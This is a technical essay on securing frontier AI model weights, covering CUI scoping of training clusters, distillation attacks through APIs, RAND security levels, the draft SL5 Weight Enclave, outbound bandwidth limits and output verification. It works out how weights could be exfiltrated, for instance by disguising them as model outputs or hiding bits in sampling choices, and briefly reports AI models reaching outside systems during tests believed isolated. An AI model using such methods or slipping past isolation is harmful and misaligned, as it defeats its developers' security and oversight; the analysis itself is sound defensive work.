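A shard is not exempt from being CUI just because it is a thousandth of the model. By that reasoning, the other 999 shards would also be exempt, and a cluster that holds the whole model would contain no CUI. Nor is a shard exempt merely because a thief could not use it alone, since an encrypted drawing is also useless by itself but still counts as CUI.

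An owner can divide a secret so that a few pieces reveal nothing. In the simplest method, the owner adds random numbers to the secret and stores those numbers elsewhere, so that the sum and the numbers each look random without the other. Ordinary shards lack this protection because each contains a readable portion of the weights, so a thief who collects half the shards has half the model. In fully sharded training, the other 99.9 percent of the weights also pass through each accelerator during every step.

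Losing an accelerator that holds one shard would do much less harm than losing a disk that holds a checkpoint, so a sensible developer would spend more on guarding the disk. CMMC Level 2 does not distinguish between CUI assets by how much CUI they hold.

### Gradients, optimiser state and add-ons

The full optimiser state contains the more precise copy of the weights, so it is clearly CUI. Whether Adam's running averages are CUI is less clear, since nobody can run a model from them. This seldom matters, because developers normally save the averages and the weights in the same checkpoint.

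Gradients are a better test of the rule. In the simplest form of training, each step subtracts the gradient *g*, multiplied by a small number *η* called the learning rate, from the weights *w*. After *T* steps, the weights are:

*w_T* = *w*₀ − *η* × (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g_(T−1)*)

Someone who has the starting weights and every gradient can therefore calculate the final weights. Adam is more complicated, but its running averages come from the same gradients, so someone who also knows the training settings can still do the calculation. The starting weights may also be easy to reproduce, since software usually generates them from a short number called a seed.

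The amount of data is a much bigger obstacle. At 2 terabytes per step and 20 seconds per step, a 60-day training run would produce about 518 petabytes of gradients. Even someone who already had yesterday's checkpoint would have to record 8.6 petabytes of gradients to bring it up to date. Today's checkpoint is only 2 terabytes, so a thief who could choose would take that instead.

The developer should still treat the gradients as CUI, because they contain enough information to reproduce protected weights. This brings no additional equipment into scope inside the cluster, where the gradients share the accelerators' memory with the weights, but it matters for equipment that carries only gradients, such as the link between two sites. A common carrier's network would be out of scope if the developer encrypted the gradients all the way between the sites, but a cloud company's private fibre network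 between its own data centres might not count as a common carrier's.

A fine-tuning add-on changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. One common method, low-rank adaptation, adds two thin tables of numbers beside each large one. A large table with 16,384 rows and columns contains about 268 million numbers. A rank-16 add-on for it uses one table of 16,384 by 16 and another of 16 by 16,384, which together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 1/512 as many. At that ratio, an add-on for the whole trillion-parameter model would take up about 4 gigabytes.

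Like a shard, the add-on is something a thief cannot run without the rest of the model, but its status depends on where it came from. Suppose a contractor takes a model with published weights and trains an add-on for it on CUI. Anyone can obtain the original model, so only the add-on needs protection, and the contractor should treat it as CUI for the same reason as a model retrained on CUI. The add-on fits on a USB stick, but accelerators have to load it to use it, and those that do are CUI assets. The contractor could run the unmodified model elsewhere.

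If instead the original weights are the secret and the developer trains the add-on only on public examples, the add-on contains little that would help anyone reconstruct those weights. It could be outside the protected information, unless the contract covers every part of the finished system. But Section 1513 would probably cover it, because its definition includes all the numerical parameters of the trained system.

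### Outputs and the API customer

A model's output is best treated as CUI only when it contains controlled information, for example when the model repeats a passage from controlled training data or summarises a controlled document that the user supplied. The model uses its weights to produce every output, but an output is not a copy of them. If a contract treated every output as CUI, each customer's phone would be a CUI asset, and the developer could hardly sell the service.

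Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. An API customer resembles an employee with a remote desktop, since both use something that stays on a server. The customer at first seems less of a risk, because the employee sees pictures of the CUI itself while the customer never sees the weights.

The comparison fails because a customer can ask a model a large number of questions and use the answers to train another model to imitate it, which is called a distillation attack. Guo and Tomlinson say attackers often do this with large-scale automated queries, citing cases that Anthropic has reported. The imitation is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the original. It may be less capable, but it can still be worth having.

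The remote-desktop exemption depends on conditions that an API customer doesn't meet. The machining firm chooses its 30 users, blocks copying and pasting, and limits where they can log in. An API is meant to let customers copy answers into their own software, and an attacker can open many accounts under different names. An intruder who sees an employee's screen can also learn only so much, because the firm has a finite number of drawings, while an attacker using an API can keep getting new answers from the model to questions they choose.

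An attacker would need to move little data. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, total 4 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. Whether a million answers would be enough depends on the skill the attacker wants to copy.

The customer's computer is out of scope under the CMMC tests because it cannot receive weights and does not protect them. This is the right result if the aim is to stop someone from copying the weights, but it would be misleading if the aim were to keep rivals from getting similar abilities. The developer has to rely on the gateway for that. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers to find suspicious patterns, and using AI to examine requests before the model answers them. These measures can catch crude attempts, but a patient attacker's questions may look like ordinary use.

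### What is left outside

The table sorts the parts of a hypothetical cluster of 8,192 accelerators whose developer separates everything it reasonably can. The table leaves out customers' machines and the developer's ordinary offices.

| Equipment | Number | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight accelerators each | 1,024 | CUI asset |
| Switches inside the cluster | 160 | CUI asset |
| Storage servers with checkpoints | 80 | CUI asset |
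| Data transfer servers | 6 | CUI asset |
| Hosts for researchers' remote desktops | 30 | CUI asset |
| Gateway servers | 20 | Security protection asset |
| Scheduling, login, key and monitoring servers | 30 | Security protection asset |
| **Total in scope** | **1,350** | |
| Servers with only raw training data | 60 | Out of scope |
| Power and cooling controllers | 40 | Out of scope |
| Researchers' laptops | 300 | Out of scope |
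| **Total out of scope** | **400** | |

Without separation, the developer would not need the remote-desktop hosts, and the other 1,720 assets would all be in scope. Separation therefore reduces the number of assets in scope by a little over a fifth, compared with nine tenths in the machining firm. Most of the reduction comes from laptops. In the data centre, 93 percent of the 1,450 pieces of equipment remain in scope, including every accelerator.

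The exact proportions depend on the invented numbers, but no reasonable change to those numbers would put the accelerators out of scope. A developer could remove some from scope by reserving them for other models, but the protected model would lose their computing power.

The assessment might be easier than the count suggests, because the 1,024 servers are built alike and the developer could describe them all in one part of its security plan. This uniformity also means that an attack that works against one server will probably work against the rest.

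Section 1513 could bring even more systems into scope. Its definition includes development data, source code and the details of methods, so if the framework follows it closely, it would also cover the 60 training-data servers and the systems where researchers write code and discuss their results. The 300 laptops could stay out of scope only if the researchers did all of that work through remote desktops too.

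## What makes an enclave small enough to defend

The argument against confining model weights to an enclave has three premises:

1. Every machine that handles protected information belongs in the enclave.
2. Training and serving a large model put its weights on thousands of machines.
3. An enclave becomes harder to defend as its machines multiply.

If all three are true, it seems that no developer can keep weights in an enclave it can defend.

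The first premise restates the CMMC test for a CUI asset. A developer could weaken it only by making the weights unreadable everywhere outside the chip. The second premise is a matter of fact. In the hypothetical cluster of 8,192 accelerators, all 1,024 accelerator servers had to stay in scope. The third premise is the most doubtful, although it sounds obvious. Even if it is true, it doesn't establish the conclusion, because an enclave can be harder to defend than a smaller one and still be defensible. A critic would have to show that a few thousand machines are too many to defend against the likely attackers.

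### Defensible against whom?

The five security levels mentioned earlier come from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level for each class and listed the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach that level.

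| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | A few centrally managed storage places, and access only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Specialised hardware for every outside connection |
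| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below. RAND places SP 800-171 at SL3, so a developer that met all 110 of its requirements would have completed one of the many measures RAND lists for stopping criminals and insiders.

RAND advises developers to centralise their copies of the weights, because a thief can ignore the well-guarded copies and take a forgotten one. At SL2 it considers this a precondition for many other controls. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies for themselves. This advice doesn't limit how many chips a model may run on, since a training cluster with thousands of accelerators can be one of the few places approved to hold the weights. RAND's overviews of the five security levels don't cap the number of machines.

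In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That would apply to one server as much as to ten thousand, so against the strongest attackers the internet connection matters more than the number of machines. The experts disagreed most about these attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

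### How the odds change with the number of machines

In fully sharded training, a thief needs to break into only one server, so more servers seem to mean more chances. Suppose each server has a probability *p* of falling to the attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* servers falls is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent for the 50 machines in the machining firm's enclave, 64 percent for 1,024 servers, and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. If this calculation described real clusters, the third premise would be almost decisive.

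But the calculation assumes the machines fail independently. This is roughly true of office computers, each of which has its own user and its own collection of old software. Servers in a cluster can all start from the same approved software and do the same job, so they mostly share their weaknesses. In the extreme case, either every server has the flaw the attacker needs or none does, and the chance of a break-in is 0.1 percent whether there is one server or 10,000.

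Using similar servers weakens security when a thief needs weights from several of them. In the arrangement Meta probably used for Llama 3, a thief would have needed access to 16 particular servers to get a complete copy. If each server had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of losing all 16 would be one in ten thousand trillion, but it would be 10 percent if they all shared the same flaw.

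Some risks grow with the number of machines, even if the machines are identical. Salpekar and colleagues reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If one in ten required a technician to visit the rack, a cluster of 1,000 servers would need about 84 visits a year, and one of 10,000 would need about 840. On each visit, the technician could swap a part or attach a device, and RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a machine. The third premise is therefore partly right about physical security, although the developer can hire more guards and escorts as the cluster grows.

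### Other measures of size

The table compares an ordinary office with a cluster whose servers run only approved code. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Office | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 10,000 |
| Different combinations of hardware and software | 60 | 5 |
| People who can log in | 300 | 40 |
| Ways for data to leave | Email, websites, USB drives, printers | Gateway and data transfer servers |
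| Sites | One, plus employees' homes | One |
| Outside companies with access | 15 | 3 |

The cluster has 33 times as many machines but is smaller by every other measure.

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. Office computers need email and the web, so data can leave from any of them. Accelerator servers need neither, so the developer can send all outside traffic through a few closely monitored machines. This works only if all other routes are closed. In 2026, AI models reached outside systems during misconfigured tests that their developers had believed were isolated. Developers should therefore keep testing the boundary by trying to get data across it.

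Each person with access can be bribed, threatened or tricked, and may also own poorly protected computers. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began on an employee's home computer, which would not have appeared in a count of the company's servers. RAND reports that the attacker used a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

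At SL3, RAND proposes letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on the output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. If the groups didn't overlap, that would be 170 people, compared with 30 in the machining firm's enclave. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others considered a limit that low unnecessary or unworkable.

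**Software.** Identical servers are easy to defend only if the software they share is limited and trustworthy. AI software often isn't, because developers build it from many open-source packages that change quickly. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, in which the attackers supplied a malicious package called torchtriton. If a developer included such a package in its cluster's approved software, all 10,000 servers would run it. But a single review of that software would protect them all, whereas the office has 60 different combinations to review.

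**Sites and companies.** Splitting the same servers between two buildings adds another set of doors, guards and technicians, and a link between the buildings. Renting the second half from a cloud company also adds that company's administrators. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, where the model's owner, the operator and the users each have something to fear from the others. At SL3, RAND would bar third-party services from accessing the weights, but would still let a developer store them in a cloud, on a network reserved for sensitive data. A developer that serves its model through two large clouds may find it harder to reduce the number of companies than the number of chips.

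By these measures, 10,000 identical servers in one building, with a few dozen trusted users and only approved code, could well be easier to defend than 300 varied office computers. The third premise uses the number of machines as a proxy for everything else that makes a network hard to defend. This works reasonably well for offices, where each extra computer usually brings another user and another set of programs, but badly for clusters.

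### When one flaw reaches every machine

A cluster of identical servers is most exposed through its management systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls these systems a "blast radius multiplier" because a break-in there can spread across the cluster. An attacker with a working method against one model of baseboard management controller can reuse it on the next server with that model. WannaCry, a ransomware attack, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The size of an enclave makes little difference in this kind of attack, since 50 servers with the same flaw are as vulnerable as 10,000.

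Buying servers with two different controller designs could make theft more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each design. If one server of either kind is enough to steal the model, the attacker's chance rises from 10 to 19 percent. Using two designs helps when the attacker has to defeat both in turn, because the chance then falls to 1 percent. A draft standard for SL5 applies this principle by requiring all traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

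The size of a cluster also makes it harder to contain an intruder. In an office, defenders often divide the network into compartments and inspect traffic between them. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these methods are less useful in a cluster because accelerators exchange so much data, and that ordinary monitoring may not keep up. It recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive part of the data centre, isolating it, and vetting the suppliers of built-in software. These measures protect the whole cluster at once, but the developer still depends more on the outer boundary than an office does.

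### The draft SL5 standard

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers write code and run experiments. It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to protected weights. These include the machines for training the model, running it, and studying its internal calculations. Each enclave must be in one facility and contain only the software it needs, and developers must test and sign all code before it runs there. Two people must approve critical operations on the protected models.

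The draft's overview keeps a Weight Enclave small by restricting its software, location, staff and outbound traffic, but it doesn't limit the number of accelerators. A company could in principle put 10,000 servers in one enclave, although it might struggle to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research, and their isolated network covers training and internal use. To sell the same model to the public, a company would need a connection that this network doesn't have.

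It is harder to establish how far AI companies already restrict access to their weights in these ways. In 2024 RAND found that their safety policies often named the attackers to guard against but had no concrete plans yet for security measures. It also accepted that companies cannot responsibly disclose all their defences. The SL5 draft gives some idea of the measures their security staff have since discussed. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy, but state that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement, so the draft doesn't commit either company to building a Weight Enclave.

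### Controlled research on university clusters

Universities offer the nearest precedent, because some hold CUI for defense research on computing clusters, which their scientists normally share. Summit 7's *CMMC Compliance for Regulated Research* warns that if one project processes CUI on a shared cluster, the whole system may come into scope. The university must then either isolate the controlled work or secure everything. Summit 7 sells help with this, but its warning is consistent with the CMMC tests.

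Purdue University chose a separate machine, the Weber cluster, for research that falls under export controls or SP 800-171, according to its *Weber cluster available for high-performance computing with controlled research*. The boundary for its CMMC assessment included both Weber and an environment in a government cloud. In July 2026 the university obtained Level 2 certification after an independent assessor found that it met all 110 requirements, according to *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification*.

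Other universities have set up separate environments. Georgia Tech scored 110 for its research enclave, Shield. CU Boulder obtained Level 2 certification in April 2026 for a secure computing environment called the Preserve, and Michigan State University's *MSU achieves key research security milestone* (2026) reports Level 2 certification for its Regulated Research Enclave. The San Diego Supercomputer Center completed a full CMMC assessment as a host for CUI, according to *SDSC Elevates and Ensures Secure Research Infrastructure for DOW Projects* (Paton, 2025). The University of Utah's *Citadel* describes an enclave for CUI that is separate even from the university's environment for health data.

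Level 1, which doesn't cover CUI, is easier to meet without isolation. Boston University's ordinary shared cluster meets it, according to *BU Information Security Update on Federal Research Requirements*. UC San Diego planned to go further by adding a shared cluster to its list of compliant research enclaves in December 2025.

These cases show that a computing cluster can pass a Level 2 assessment, but they are weaker evidence about AI clusters. The universities' controlled machines are probably much smaller, and assessors checked them against the 110 requirements, which are much easier to meet than the demands of withstanding a leading state. Most of the universities also avoided the hardest problem by moving controlled work to its own environment, which they could do because most of their research is not controlled. An AI developer's most valuable model may occupy most of its accelerators,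 so a separate cluster for that model would be nearly as large as the original.

A university cluster is harder to defend than a developer's accelerators in one respect, because its users come from many departments and bring their own programs. A developer could restrict its accelerators to a short list of approved programs.

In February 2024, NIST published guidance for such machines, which it calls high-performance computing systems. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223), by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, divides a system into four zones, so a security team can set rules for each zone instead of for each machine. NIST later adapted this four-zone map for AI data centres.

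The companion document, the supercomputer overlay SP 800-234, followed in May 2026. It adapts 60 controls from NIST's moderate set of security controls to systems where speed is essential (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Staff from the Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, which have long experience of running very large computers, helped write it. Guo and Tomlinson warn, however, that new AI data centres can be far larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers. AI data centres also have a more exposed access zone, because they take requests from the public.

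### Can researchers work through a narrow interface?

A cluster is easy to defend only if few people have broad access to it, but AI researchers are used to having such access. They change their code many times a day, inspect the model when a result looks odd, and copy a checkpoint to try an idea. If security slows this work, the company may fall behind its competitors, or its researchers may find ways around the rules.

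Purdue's experience supports the objection. Before Weber, the university used a cloud environment called REED for controlled research. *Cloud to Ground Secured Computing* (2021) reports that two people had to approve each file transfer through a cumbersome process, and that staff monitored storage closely to keep costs stable. Researchers also missed the tools and familiar workflows of the university's other clusters. Purdue replaced REED with local hardware that had to meet the same security requirements, so the complaints were more about how poorly REED suited the work than about having an enclave.

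RAND's reply is that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read its weights freely. It describes several kinds of restricted access:

- Someone who only wants the model's answers can send text and receive text.
- A trusted researcher who is adapting the model can use two functions. The first takes the model's input as lists of numbers and returns the results of its last layer. The second takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the input, which shows how changing the input would change the result.
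- A researcher who needs to run arbitrary code can do so in an environment that limits how much data comes out.
- An engineer who needs unrestricted access can work in a guarded room, on a computer with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in or remove electronic devices.

The last option is the most flexible, but RAND considers it expensive and difficult to extend to many people.

A narrow interface needs careful design, because a harmless-looking function can leak the whole model. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight when the user supplies its position. At 1,000 requests a second, copying a trillion weights would take about 32 years. If each answer contained 1,000 weights, it would take 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. So the developer has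 to examine combinations of functions as well as each function separately.

Reviewing every experiment by hand would be impractical. Suppose 200 researchers each change their code ten times a day, and two reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 125 people. The developer could instead review the interface thoroughly and let researchers change their own code freely outside it. The SL5 draft similarly has AI models run their experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclave.

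This approach suits evaluation and much of the work of adapting a model. It works less well for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal calculations, and for finding faults such as the 32 corrupted parameters in Meta's training run. RAND acknowledges that popular software for both kinds of work gives full access to the weights and so meets none of its conditions. Developers would have to rewrite these tools to run inside the enclave and return only small results, or send the researchers to the guarded room. They could also let researchers test new methods on smaller or older models whose weights need less protection. But some problems appear only in the largest model, and a team that has to book time in the guarded room will take longer to find them.

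## Limiting how much data can leave the enclave

A developer that can't reduce the number of chips holding its weights can still restrict the enclave's outside connections. Weights take up terabytes, while the answers and measurements people need from a model can be much smaller. If data can leave the enclave only very slowly, an intruder who controls every server inside may still need months or years to send out a complete copy.

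An outbound limit caps how much data can leave the enclave in a given period. Security staff normally look for suspicious transfers and block them, but this works only if they recognise the transfer in time. A limit counts every byte, so it also slows transfers that are disguised or that nobody has noticed. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits only in passing, as an option for some high-security AI data centres. The draft SL5 standard relies on them much more heavily.

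### How long a theft would take

The time a theft takes is the size of the copy divided by the outbound limit. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out the trillion-parameter model's 2 terabytes would take about 23 days. A thief would probably shrink the copy first, for example by rounding the weights to 4 bits, which would cut its size to a quarter.

| Outbound limit | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 0.5 TB (4-bit weights) |
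|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 58 days |
| 10 kB per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

The 4-bit copy may be somewhat less capable, but it would still be worth stealing. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model, not on the file it keeps in storage.

The developer also has to decide how long the limit should keep an intruder from getting a full copy out. If it is confident of finding any intruder within 90 days, it can allow about 64 kilobytes per second, because the 4-bit copy would take 90 days to leave at that rate. If it wants two years of protection even from an intruder it never finds, it can allow only about 8 kilobytes per second. The lower limit makes more sense against a state that may stay hidden for years, and after two years a newer model may have made the stolen one much less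 valuable.

These figures assume that the thief can use the whole limit. Legitimate results would normally take up part of it, and someone might notice if the thief blocked them to make room for weights. But a developer cannot rely on this, since the thief might disguise weights as ordinary results.

The limit also has to cover every way data can leave the enclave. A gigabit network cable carries 125 megabytes per second, so a single forgotten connection on the management network could let out all 2 terabytes in under four and a half hours.

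### The Weight Enclave

Thiergart and colleagues describe their standard as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and expect to revise it considerably. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the draft's six authors, including the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as the task force's team. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators take part in the technical work. No law or contract rule requires developers to follow the draft.

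The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is impossible if they start construction only after that decision. The draft is written as a supplement to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

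The assumed attacker has the money and staff described earlier, expertise years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades. Some defences will probably fail against such an attacker, and the limit on outbound data is meant to keep working even when they do.

In this design, a researcher works on the isolated outer network. The network can link several offices and data centres through encrypted lines, but all its equipment must be in rooms built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and no wireless devices. Outside data, such as new training text, first goes to a separate staging area for screening.

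The researcher can write and try code outside the Weight Enclave. Once the developer has tested and signed the code, it can run in the enclave, whose machines reject unsigned code. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside the enclave, so an intruder with a researcher's password can't type a command that copies the weights.

The enclave then runs the approved code and returns the results to the outer network through a boundary where hardware limits how much data can leave. A limit set in ordinary software would be weaker because an intruder who took over the software could raise it. The hardware could be a separate device that sends data at a fixed rate and accepts no commands from inside the enclave.

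Anything too large for the limit, such as a complete checkpoint, must leave on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must be in a single facility, so a company may need several, but it must not connect them directly by network.

A thief who gets weights past the limiter still has to get them out of an isolated network inside guarded buildings. But the thief could slowly collect them on an ordinary disk in the outer network, where the rules on software are looser, and carry out the disk when the copy is complete. The draft therefore also calls for records of how much data crosses the boundary, searches for hidden data, and regular tests in which staff try to get information out.

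Thiergart and colleagues do not set a numerical limit. They say the limit should depend on the model's size and the attacker, and they list its exact values among their open questions. Leaving the number open is reasonable for a first draft, but it determines which kinds of work are possible inside the enclave.

### Are outputs really smaller than weights?

The draft assumes that protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and says a company needs other controls if they are not. This assumption would not hold for a large public service.

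In the earlier example, a developer serves 12,500 copies of the trillion-parameter model. If each copy writes 1,000 tokens per second for all its users combined, the service produces about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. A token takes roughly four bytes as ordinary text, but only 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes, if the enclave sends it as a position in a list of 200,000 possible tokens. The whole service would then send out 27.5 megabytes per second, or 2.4 terabytes a day.

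That is more than a full copy of the weights every day. An intruder who could use all of this capacity could copy out the 4-bit version in five hours. Compressing the text would help a little, but the developer would have to shrink it by a factor of about 3,500 to meet the two-year target of 8 kilobytes per second. Images add to the problem, because a one-megabyte image takes as much capacity as about 450,000 tokens.

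A single copy of the model sends out only 2.2 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the 4-bit weights would take seven years to leave, and the 16-bit weights 29 years. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends more on how many copies send their answers through the same boundary than on the size of the model.

The developer could divide the service into 1,250 small enclaves, each with about ten copies of the model. An intruder in one enclave would need around 260 days to take the 4-bit weights. But every enclave holds the complete model, so an intruder in all of them could take a different portion from each and finish as quickly as if the service were undivided. The enclaves would probably run the same software, so a single flaw might give an intruder access to all of them.

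Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research. Internal research produces less traffic than a public service, though the difference may be smaller than expected. If 1,000 copies of the model doing research each write 1,000 tokens per second, together they produce 2.2 megabytes per second, enough to transmit the 4-bit weights in under three days.

Outbound data is easier to limit when the model is used for internal research than when it serves the public, because the company can choose what needs to leave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results and extracting only the necessary information before sending anything out. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, and a weaker model on the outer network could write the code. Stealing the 4-bit weights would take about 260 days if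 1 percent of the text leaves the enclave, and seven years if 0.1 percent does. Incoming data does not count toward the outbound limit, so the model can read long files and test results without using any of that limit.

A customer who asks for a program needs the whole program, and usually wants it within seconds. The developer could hold back the model's reasoning but not most of the answer. A hard cap would also delay everyone's answers at busy times. Setting it high enough for the busiest hour would prevent this, but would allow more data out than necessary for the rest of the day. A company that followed the draft could keep its best model in the enclave for research and sell a less dangerous one, which the draft allows to run outside, but it would lose the income from selling its best model, at least until it had a better one.

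### Checking the answers

If a service has to send out large amounts of text, the developer can still check that the text came from the model by having a second machine with the same weights repeat the calculation and compare the results. This check is useful because an intruder who controls a server can make it send something other than the model's answer, including pieces of the weights disguised as one.

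This is hard because the model calculates a probability for every possible token at each step, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The checker therefore needs the random numbers the server was supposed to use, and the server must not be able to choose them. Accelerators also round their results slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, the checker may pick one and an honest server the other.

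Such differences leave some room to hide data, but much less than before. Suppose the checker has to accept either of two tokens at one position in every 100. An intruder could hide at most about one bit per 100 tokens. In the service with 1.1 trillion tokens a day, that is 1.35 gigabytes a day, so getting the 4-bit weights out would take about a year instead of five hours. By this estimate, checking could restore much of the protection that a public service loses by raising its outbound limit.

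The developer could catch a large theft by checking a small random sample of answers. If it checked 1 percent, and every altered answer in the sample failed the check, an intruder who altered 500 answers would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping notice. At 1,000 tokens each, those 500 answers could carry about 1.1 megabytes, a tiny part of the model. The checks would need little extra computing, because a checker can process all the tokens of an existing answer together, while the original server had to generate them one at a time.

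False alarms could be a bigger problem. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the service sends about 1.1 billion answers a day, so checking 1 percent means checking 11 million. If the checker wrongly rejected one in 10,000 of those, staff would get about 1,100 false alarms a day. They would have to look for patterns, such as a server whose answers fail the check unusually often, instead of investigating each alarm. The checker also holds the weights, so it should be inside the enclave and send out only its verdicts.

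At least one developer has tried this. Anthropic says in the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap that it has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began signing all text its models send between its internal systems, so that the receiving machine can detect changes made along the way. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault so far.

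Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it sees several ways to reach high confidence and does not want to suggest that only a mathematical proof would do. The project's stated aim is to ensure that nobody has tampered with the model's text, not specifically to stop theft of the weights, but the same check would help with both. The roadmap shows that a check can run on a large service, but it gives no error rates or costs, so it does not show how much hidden data could still get past the check.

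### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic used a form of outbound limit before the SL5 draft appeared. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, which included more than 100 security controls. One of them was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. The company's security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying a model.

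At that stage the controls depended at least partly on detecting the theft. Anthropic expected that its limits would eventually be so low that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It did not give the limits or say whether hardware enforced them. Anthropic's accompanying report describes the ASL-3 security measures as protection against non-state attackers, who are much easier to defend against than the SL5 attacker.

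The company found that the controls also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to learn what data was leaving and why before they could limit it. Other developers could expect the same benefit, since a company that has never measured its outgoing data can't tell which of it is unusual.

It is unclear how far the controls have developed since then. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep improving them, but they do not appear in the public version of its October 2026 roadmap. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the company removes details that could help attackers before publishing the roadmap.

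The roadmap covers isolated networks, which the SL5 design also requires, in more detail. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run its own workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It had not tried to give the prototypes equally strict physical security, and it did not publish the productivity loss it measured.

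In the October plan, Anthropic partly changed its mind. A system that runs a finished model needs only a few kinds of traffic, while researchers need many tools and often change their code. Anthropic could therefore isolate the systems that run finished models and still be right that isolating all its research would take longer.

### The cost to training across sites

An outbound limit makes it very hard to train one model across several sites. In the earlier example of two sites training the trillion-parameter model together, each sends the other about 2 terabytes every 20 seconds, or 100 gigabytes per second. The limit of 10 kilobytes per second is ten million times lower, so a single exchange would take more than six years.

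The developer could move the data on disks instead. A van could cover the 700 miles between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites in about half a day. But with one exchange a day, each site would complete 4,320 training steps between exchanges, and a 60-day run would have 60 exchanges instead of 259,200. The two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the developer would need a training method that could combine them without losing much of the training progress.

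Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rule, or may need very different methods. Their speculative example is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Reinforcement learning may suit this better than initial training because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which a site can do for a while with slightly outdated weights. Nobody yet knows whether a leading model trained this way would be as good as one trained conventionally.

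The alternative is to allow a fast encrypted link between enclaves. The outbound limit would not protect that route, since a 100-gigabyte-per-second link can carry the whole model in 20 seconds. Security would depend entirely on the encryption and the equipment at each end. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can secure such a link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

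How much the single-facility rule limits a developer depends on how much computing power it can put in one place. A company with one very large site could still train a leading model under the rule, but a company with the same number of chips spread across five cities could not use them all for one training run. A company that followed the rule would also be at a disadvantage against a rival that ignored it, unless both had to follow it. A large campus may count as one facility. The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic between buildings, which suggests that some enclaves will need such connections.

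Running a finished model at several sites is much easier. The developer can deliver the weights to each site's enclave on an encrypted disk whenever it releases a new version. The sites don't need a fast connection to each other because each copy serves its own users.

### What an outbound limit cannot stop

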